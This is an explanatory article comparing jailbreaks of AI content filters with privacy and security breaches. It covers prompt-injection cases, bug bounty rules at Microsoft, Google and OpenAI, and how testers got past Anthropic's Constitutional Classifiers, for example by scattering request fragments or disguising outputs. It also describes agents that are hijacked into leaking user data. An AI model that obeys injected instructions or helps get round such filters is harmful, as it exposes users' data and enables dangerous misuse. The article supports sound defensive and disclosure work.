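# Content filters in AI systems, and why bypassing one differs from breaching privacy or security

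## What content filters are for, and three kinds of failure

A content filter is any mechanism that blocks an AI system from receiving or producing certain material. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot use filters to stop them from explaining how to make a weapon, producing sexual images of children or encouraging a suicidal user. The filters also block much that is merely rude or off-topic. Users sometimes get past them with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

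An AI assistant can also fail by disclosing one person's data to another, or by letting a stranger take control of it and act through its owner's account. Whether bypassing a content filter is less serious than these failures, as many people believe, depends on what the filter was meant to stop and who is harmed when it fails.

### Where a rule can sit

A chat assistant is built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of writing to continue a text piece by piece. In the simplest product, the model only replies to what the user types. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by reading mail, browsing or running code. An agent's bad step can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a chat assistant's bad answer stays on the screen until somebody uses it.

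The earliest place to enforce a rule is in the model's training. Refusal training teaches the main model to decline certain requests. The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, can then add written rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Neither method guarantees that the model will follow the rules. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a running collection of posts, the independent software developer Simon Willison explains that the operator's rules, the user's question and any document the model reads all reach it as one sequence of numbers, with no hard boundary between instructions and other material. Training has still made attacks much harder. In June 2026, Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts all failed. He would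 not rely on that result where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

A company can also put a classifier around the model, a smaller model that scores each request or answer and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Because the classifier is separate, a prompt that works on the main model may not work on it. But its judgements are statistical, so it lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Willison's example of a false positive is a system administrator's question about how to kill all the Apache processes on a server (Apache is web server software, and "kill" is the ordinary word for stopping a program).

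Classifiers can judge actions as well as words. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested one that vets its coding agent's commands. According to Willison, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier would have blocked 89% of such actions. An outside firm then tried 720 times to hijack the protected agent and failed every time. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that he says works 80% of the time. This contrast fits an earlier study, in which 14 researchers let attackers adapt to each of 12 published defences. Most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Willison reports that the attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and that human competitors beat all 12. A low failure rate against a fixed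 list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

The remaining place is ordinary software, which enforces access control through rules that fix which data and actions a user or program may reach. These rules apply however persuasive a request sounds. Claude's page-fetching tool, for instance, could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so an instruction to send private data out inside an invented address would fail. The rule had a gap, because the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul used a site full of such links to make Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by withdrawing permission to follow those links, whereas repairs to a classifier are rarely so clean. But access rules cannot distinguish a chemistry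 lesson from a recipe for poison gas when both are text going to the same authorised user, so a company has to rely on judgements about meaning for that distinction.

### Reasons for filtering

Companies usually list forbidden content by subject. Microsoft's classification of AI vulnerabilities, for example, has headings for hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, election integrity and several more. The reason behind each rule is more useful than the subject for judging how bad a bypass is.

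Some material is illegal to make or hold. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, and in many countries creating one is a crime even if nobody else sees it. Microsoft's security team does not accept reports of this material and directs people to other channels.

Other material, such as a fake nude of a classmate or an invented criminal accusation, harms an identifiable person who takes no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. Rules against naming strangers in photographs also guard against this kind of harm. In January 2025, Willison reproduced a system prompt for OpenAI's browsing agent Operator that included such a rule, which covered even famous people.

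Filters also exist because some information could enable mass harm or cyberattacks. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Microsoft counts only output "that demonstrates information not readily available publicly". Its malicious uses category covers content that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed for a harmful act. Both tests depend on capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools and sources. The text itself hurts nobody, but a reader could use it to cause harm.

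Replies that could endanger the user call for a different kind of care because the person asking is also the person at risk. Examples include requests for methods of suicide or for encouragement to stop eating.

The last group is lawful material that the operator does not want. The system prompt for OpenAI's Operator agent instructed the model to refuse tasks involving song lyrics, alcohol, cigarettes and gambling, alongside weapons and controlled substances. Willison guesses that the lyrics rule reflects a fear of lawsuits from the music industry. Similarly, a bank might block profanity on its help page to protect its reputation, and a bypass would cause it some embarrassment.

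These groups overlap, and the law on hate speech in particular differs from country to country. The acceptable rate of false positives also varies widely between groups. An operator might reasonably block many chemistry students' harmless questions to stop one nerve-agent recipe, but it would be foolish to block as many harmless customer messages to stop one swear word.

### Three failures and their threat models

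In a content bypass, a user obtains material that the safeguards should have stopped. In a privacy breach, private data reach someone who has no right to them. If an attacker deliberately moves the data out, this is called exfiltration. In a system security breach, an outsider makes the system use authority that the outsider does not have, for instance to send messages from somebody else's account. Prompt injection can cause such a breach. A third party hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

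The US standards agency NIST makes similar distinctions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the property they violate, which the OECD summarises as availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, it adds misuse violations. Cisco explains that these attacks aim to produce output that could harm others, and gives the example of an attacker bypassing a model's defences to obtain it. By that account, a content bypass can have victims other than the user.

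The table compares the usual threat model for each kind of failure. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and whom they would harm.

| | Content bypass | Privacy breach | System security breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user, by means of a jailbreak | An outsider or a curious insider; sometimes nobody, when a software fault exposes the data | An outsider, often by means of prompt injection |
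| What the attacker wants | Forbidden text, images or code | Somebody's data | Control over somebody's account or tools |
| Whom it harms | Depends on the content: nobody, the user, a person in an image, or the public | The person whose data leak | The account holder, and others whom the account can reach |
| Did that person consent? | The user did, at least formally; a third person did not | No | No |
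| Further step before harm | Usually somebody must use or publish the output; none where making it is already the offence | None, since the disclosure is itself a harm, though fraud or blackmail may follow | Often none, since the agent's action takes effect at once |
| Can anyone undo it? | The company can block the method, but cannot recall the output | Hardly: a password can change, a medical history cannot | In part: backups restore files, but stolen data stay stolen |
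| Defence that fits | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring for repeated misuse | Access control, collecting and keeping less data | Access control, narrow permissions, human approval of risky actions |

A single prompt can cause more than one of these failures. Microsoft (2024) lists leaked data, ransomware and a rigged loan decision among the possible results of a jailbreak, and concludes that a jailbreak should be rated by its consequences rather than having a severity of its own. Microsoft considers harmful text that only one user sees an isolated and limited incident, but more severe if other people could see the output or if the system could carry out automated actions.

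### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 and has complained ever since that people confuse it with jailbreaking. In a March 2024 post, he defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model, which works by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and poorly written software runs it.

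Willison's favourite example is an assistant with access to its owner's mailbox. The owner asks it to find a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. A stranger then sends an email with an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Both requests involve searching the mail and forwarding something, and neither is about a forbidden topic. A filter that looks for dangerous content would miss the second, because the only thing wrong with that request is who made it. Willison therefore warns developers against buying a detector trained on jailbreaks and expecting it to stop injections.

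How much damage an injection does depends on what the application can reach. A translation app that starts talking like a pirate harms nobody. OpenAI describes the dangerous combination as a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In October 2025, Meta proposed a similar design rule, under which an agent without human supervision should have at most two of the following in one session: exposure to untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is meant to limit the damage from an injection, on the assumption that some will succeed.

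Organizations define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party, someone other than the user or the AI. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Microsoft calls a user's own malicious prompt "direct" injection and a poisoned document "indirect" injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats jailbreaking and injection as different techniques, but classifies typing an override into a translation app as direct injection. That is also injection by Willison's test, because the app joins the user's text to the developer's prompt. OpenAI's narrower definition is more useful for comparing harms because it always involves an attacker other than the user.

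The techniques do exploit a common weakness. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison summarised in June 2026, found that models distinguish their own privileged text from a user's largely by its style, regardless of the tags around it. When the researchers reworded attack passages so that they no longer resembled the privileged text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Both a user who wants forbidden text and a stranger who wants somebody's mail can exploit this weakness.

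### The argument that a content bypass is less serious

Microsoft disclosed a jailbreak called Crescendo, which leads a model to forbidden content through a series of small steps, usually in fewer than ten turns. The attack defeated content filtering, but Microsoft noted that it did not directly threaten the privacy of other users or the security of the system. On the same page, Microsoft still described detailed instructions for illegal activities as a very serious result of a bypass. Willison calls the risks of prompt injection far more serious than those of jailbreaking, where the most common harm is an embarrassing screenshot.

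The argument has three premises. The first is that the user receives only what they asked for. The second is that much of it is available elsewhere, so the bypass adds little to what a determined person could already do. The third is that the bypass crosses no one else's boundary, whereas a leak or a hijacked account harms someone who never consented.

The first premise fails if the output reaches anyone besides the person who requested it, or if the system acts on the request instead of just answering it. The premise is also weaker when a request is poor evidence of consent, as with a child or a user in a suicidal crisis.

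Whether people can get the same help elsewhere is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each model. Willison wrote in March 2024 that he had not heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbroken model's help, and that motivated offenders had plenty of other sources. That reasoning fails when a model lets people do something they otherwise couldn't, perhaps by finding an unknown flaw in a particular piece of software or by guiding a novice through steps that scattered sources leave unclear. The comparison has to include other AI models as well as libraries and search engines. If a rival model gives the same help without a jailbreak, jailbreaking this one adds little, even if its output looks alarming.

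Bypassing a content filter can violate other people's boundaries. It does so immediately if the forbidden content is an image of a real person who did not agree to it. The violation comes later, and is less visible, if the user carries out an attack with the model's help. A jailbreak that gives access to someone else's tools or data also violates their boundaries, though it is also a privacy or security breach.

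Even if all three premises hold for the typical case, ranking the failures by their typical harm may not match ranking them by their worst. Most bypasses may be trivial while a few are catastrophic, and privacy breaches range from exposing one email address to exposing a full medical record.

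## How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI rank reported failures

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all publish rules on which AI failures they want reported and how urgently they treat them. Most of these rules belong to bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers to report flaws privately so that the company can fix them before anyone exploits them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than 700 researchers a total of over $17 million in 2025 ("VRP" stands for vulnerability reward program). Microsoft's latest annual total was over $20 million for 562 researchers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

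A severity rating is the label, such as Critical or Low, that a company's security staff give a reported flaw. It helps them decide what to fix first and, in many programmes, whether to pay the researcher.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft rates the manipulation of an AI model by its effect on security. It rates a prompt injection flaw Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. The same ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it.

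A required click makes an attack less likely to succeed, because some people will never click and others will notice something odd, but those who do click lose the same data. Microsoft's scale therefore combines how bad an outcome is with how easily it can happen. The ratings are only guidelines. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, in *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, described a one-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot as critical, although it would likely be rated Important under Microsoft's table.

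Microsoft rates inference attacks separately. In these attacks, someone questions a model through its normal interface and uses the answers to infer something about the model or the data behind it. Microsoft accepts a report only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence in the inference, and it bases the rating on how confidential the information is.

| Attack | What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
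|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | The missing part of a record that the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Individual records from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
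| Input extraction | What other users typed | Important | Low | Low |
| Model theft | The model's architecture or weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Critical | Important | Low |

The confidentiality classes come from Microsoft's older severity scale for online services. Payment data and customer data are highly confidential, unreleased source code is confidential, and published financial reports are public. Microsoft defines the two upper classes by the harm that disclosure would do to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. This company-centered view of privacy produces some odd results. Real-time location data are classed as "general", presumably because Microsoft assumes nobody can tie them to a person, although a leaked location could be very dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner. Theft of a confidential model also ranks above extraction of another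 user's confidential messages.

Microsoft does not regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. The user learns what the operator told the model to do, which may be embarrassing or commercially useful, but no other customer loses anything. If an operator had put a password in the system prompt, the real problem would be the exposed password rather than the extraction itself.

Microsoft gives content-related issues no severity rating. It decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the model's answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the system. Its list of categories includes both profanity and weapons information. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and invites reports about harm to society, which it says will help it revise its standards.

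The lack of a rating has affected researchers' earnings. Under Microsoft's Copilot bounty terms, last revised in November 2024, only Critical and Important flaws qualified for payment. Critical flaws earned $12,000 to $30,000, depending on the quality of the report, and Important ones earned $4,000 to $12,000. Microsoft said that offensive replies typically earned nothing, as did injections whose output only the attacker would see. It has since widened its bounties to cover more third-party and open-source code. ITPro reports that Microsoft's cloud programmes now pay up to $100,000 per vulnerability.

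### Google's AI reward programme

Google began paying for reports of some AI flaws in 2023, under a programme that covered abuse of its products. Its criteria at the time included prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google also excluded harmful answers already available online, which is a simple way to test whether the AI gave the user a new capability.

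The boundaries confused people, and two Google security managers admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear" (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program with a single set of rules in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (October 2025).

Google's highest basic reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Google Search or the Gemini apps. The maximum for extracting sensitive data from the same products is $15,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays less for account tampering in products outside the flagship group. Multipliers can raise the reward for a single report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

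Google's reward programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. But it pays for reports of data theft through AI products, and prompt injection is a common way to steal that data. Google therefore probably won't pay for an injection that only changes what the model writes, but will pay for one that leads to a listed harm. It asks users to report objectionable content through the feedback buttons in its products instead.

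### OpenAI's two public bounties and its private one

OpenAI's bug bounty formerly excluded almost all problems with model behaviour. OpenAI directed researchers to report these through a separate form and paid them nothing, apart from occasional rewards for academic work. It promised legal protection to researchers who followed the policy.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangerous failures that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It runs alongside the older Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move a report from one to the other. The new programme pays for prompt injections in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. It also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning, and other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the researcher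 can show plausible and material harm.

A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. That threshold helps staff confirm a report, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that worked on one recipient in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people could expect about 1,000 victims.

OpenAI's programme excludes general jailbreaks, such as prompts that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them.

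OpenAI handles reports about the most dangerous content privately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made the model answer all five of its biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Only vetted applicants could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent, moved testing to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

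By comparison, the public safety programme pays at most $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible flaw (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). The security programme pays far more than either. OpenAI raised its maximum to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

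### One flaw with five possible results

Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes an AI assistant ignore its instructions. In the first three rows of the table below, the researcher types it into their own session. In the last two, an attacker plants it in material that someone else's assistant will read. The Microsoft payments come from the company's 2024 terms.

| What the wording produces | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
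|---|---|---|---|
| Rude language | Content issue with no severity rating; no payment | Outside the reward programme; product feedback only | Out of scope |
| The system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Under the 2023 criteria, in scope only if the prompt held sensitive information | Not named in the announcement; possibly in scope if it exposes proprietary information |
| Weapons information that is not publicly available | Content issue with no severity rating, though it fits a listed category | Outside the reward programme; product feedback only | Outside the public programme; up to $50,000 privately for a universal biological jailbreak |
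| Another user's data, after that user clicks | Important; up to $12,000 | Up to $15,000 in a flagship product | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time |
| The same data without a click | Critical; up to $30,000 | Up to $15,000 in a flagship product | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time |

The same weakness in the model could cause all five cases, but Microsoft's response ranges from "not a vulnerability" to its highest rating, depending on what the attacker obtains and from whom.

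Microsoft leaves both the weapons answer and the rude language off its severity scale, so the table does not show that the company considers weapons information less harmful than a stolen mailbox. OpenAI's rewards suggest that it considers some content bypasses more harmful than security flaws, since its top reward for a biological jailbreak is more than six times its top reward for a hijacked agent. Rewards are an imperfect measure of harm because they also reflect how hard a flaw is to find and how few people have the skills to look for it. Still, a $50,000 reward for a content bypass suggests that OpenAI does not consider all such bypasses trivial.

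### Why the companies keep jailbreaks separate

Google has explained its reasons most fully, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the first year of its AI rewards. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so staff find it hard to say whom it has harmed. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so the company could pay for them forever without fixing the underlying problem.

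Google notes in the same review that even confirming a report can be difficult. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an engineer who fails to reproduce a result cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the behaviour is rare. Kotsovinos and Flynn give a different reason for sending complaints about content through the feedback buttons, which is that the buttons record details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. They add that the remedy for bad content is long-term safety training across the whole model. A conventional vulnerability, by contrast, often has a specific cause that an engineer can remove.

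Sorting reports also takes more work than it used to. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, partly because researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Paying for reports of every kind of jailbreak would probably attract many more submissions, because anyone who can type a prompt can attempt a jailbreak.

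These are good reasons not to pay for every rude reply, but they are much weaker for dangerous information. The "own session" argument assumes that only the user is affected, which is untrue when someone seeks help with a biological weapon, and Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". The problem of duplicates also has at least a partial solution. OpenAI set five fixed questions and offered its full reward only to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all of them, so its staff did not have to compare thousands of slightly different successes. Google said in its first-year review that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to classify them, but its 2025 programme still excluded jailbreaks.

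### The objection that dangerous jailbreaks go unreported

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who discover a serious jailbreak often have nowhere safe to report it. Both have found universal jailbreaks in leading models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. They therefore know the reporting channels well, but they also have a professional interest in improving them.

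In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. The researchers also tried Google's feedback tools, which let them mark an individual reply as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and could not track their reports. Omitting the method is a serious defect if Google's engineers need to repair the general weakness, because a complaint about one answer may be little help in preventing others.

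Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks necessarily takes long-term work. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, reporting a jailbreak quickly to the right team could be very valuable, even though other jailbreaks remain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

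The private bounties have also drawn criticism. A researcher must be accepted, sign an NDA and let the company grade the report under criteria that outsiders cannot see. The company has an incentive to play down a finding that embarrasses it. It may even have a legal motive to ignore unsolicited reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone suing it for negligence, though this is only a possible explanation. The NDA is also a problem when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to OpenAI may not be free to warn Google, while anyone who discovers it independently can use it against both.

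The companies can reasonably argue for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it would give it to the people the filter was meant to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They want NDAs to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. They also want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks already accepts reports without an NDA. From December 2026, Google will go further for ordinary vulnerabilities in its general bounty program by automatically publishing reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the repair.

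OpenAI's decision to make its biological bounty permanent answers one complaint, that such programmes open only for short periods, but the vetting and the NDA remain. People can also report most kinds of harmful content to Microsoft's security team, although it gives these reports no severity rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show convincingly that several reporting channels work badly, but they have no count of how many dangerous jailbreaks went unreported as a result.

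For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. It would publish statistics on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix, and participating companies would fund the rewards. The proposal is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. A clearing house would face the same flood of poor submissions that forced Google to close part of its open-source bounty, and it would need specialists to judge whether a weapons answer was accurate. But it could do that work once for the whole industry and would have less reason than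 a developer to prefer a low rating.

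## Inside one content filter: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has published two papers on how the filter works, how much computing power it uses and how people got past it.

The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A novice trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions in a row and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use. If a project has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues base the 60% figure on their most successful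 tester. The calculation somewhat overstates the filter's protection, because an attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, and a trained chemist might need help with only one.

### From written rules to a working filter

The filter starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry. The filter covers only the subjects listed in its constitution, so it does not defend against prompt injection.

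Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates these examples, rewords them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The same kind of model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Outside contractors supply ordinary harmless requests, which help reduce false positives.

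Anthropic adapts two language models into classifiers by training them on this material. The input classifier scores the user's request. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the main model, since a coded answer could get past the second classifier.

The main model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Each training example has one label for the whole answer, and training penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and that label. As training proceeds, the estimate depends more and more on the highest score so far, because in real use a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

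A keyword list costs far less to run, but it only matches strings of letters. A list containing "mustard gas" would block a First World War essay that mentions it and miss the same term in a language the list doesn't cover. General moderation models consider meaning, but they usually sort text into broad categories such as violence or hate, which don't separate a lesson on nerve agents from a recipe for making them. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as the filter, using three styles of prompt. Their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

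The classifiers score text, so a toxicologist and a terrorist who type the same words will get the same score. *From 'Catching Bad Words' to 'Understanding Bad Intent'*, a post from the United Nations University, therefore slightly overstates the change when it presents the newer version of the filter as a step towards understanding intent.

### The first version and its tests in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants and estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval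 of 3,242 to 7,417. VentureBeat reported nearly 185 people and roughly 3,000 hours, which is below that interval.

The participants submitted 113 reports, and none of them answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in full detail. Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the filter, either by rewording questions until they were almost harmless or by producing very long answers that scored points through volume. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it as a failure of the classifier, although a real attacker could have exploited the same fault.

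The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that needed less computing, covered only chemical weapons, and had a longer list of permitted content. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without these classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, while the 0.38-point figure comes from the later classifiers. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

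In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. A later Anthropic post says its bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak. The paper reports none from the bug bounty, so the post probably means this public trial.

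Anthropic argues that the trial was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. The grader immediately told them whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week. But a real attacker could spend more than a week trying and would not report the results to Anthropic.

Willison was disappointed that the first bounty set a universal jailbreak as its goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The case for focusing on universal jailbreaks is strong when the attacker is a novice who needs help at every step, but much weaker when the attacker is an expert stuck on a single step.

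### The successor of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through innocent-looking material for the model to reassemble, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the request, would not flag it. These attacks also made the model less capable. In tests of two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

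Anthropic's first fix was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. This increased the filter's computation by 50%. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lighter classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the heavier classifier. A false alarm at the first stage now uses some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

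The final version replaces that first classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of one open model, for which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger it. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with roughly equal weight.

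The table gives the results for the older design and for each stage of the new one. A high-risk bypass got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older filter = 100) |
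|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty; outside experts later found some | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow" run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored conversations alongside the live service. The 3.5 in the last column is a share of the older filter's cost, not of Claude's. According to Anthropic, the final version would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* has different figures, including a refusal rate of 0.036%, because those figures are for the two classifiers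 in sequence.

Anthropic says the new refusal rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% rate from 2025. It is only about a third lower than the 0.073% rate of the older filter as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own comparison.

The evidence for greater robustness is also thinner than the table suggests. At the older filter's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk bypasses. If bypasses occur independently, a filter no more robust than the older one would still have one or none about 12% of the time. The reduction in computation is much better established. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that any version is unbreakable, and they report that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools, after the paid testers had found none.

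### What moving the threshold does

Very few people ask Claude about nerve agents in order to make them, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

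The company can move the threshold to block more or less. The rates below are invented for illustration, and the middle row is the case just described.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
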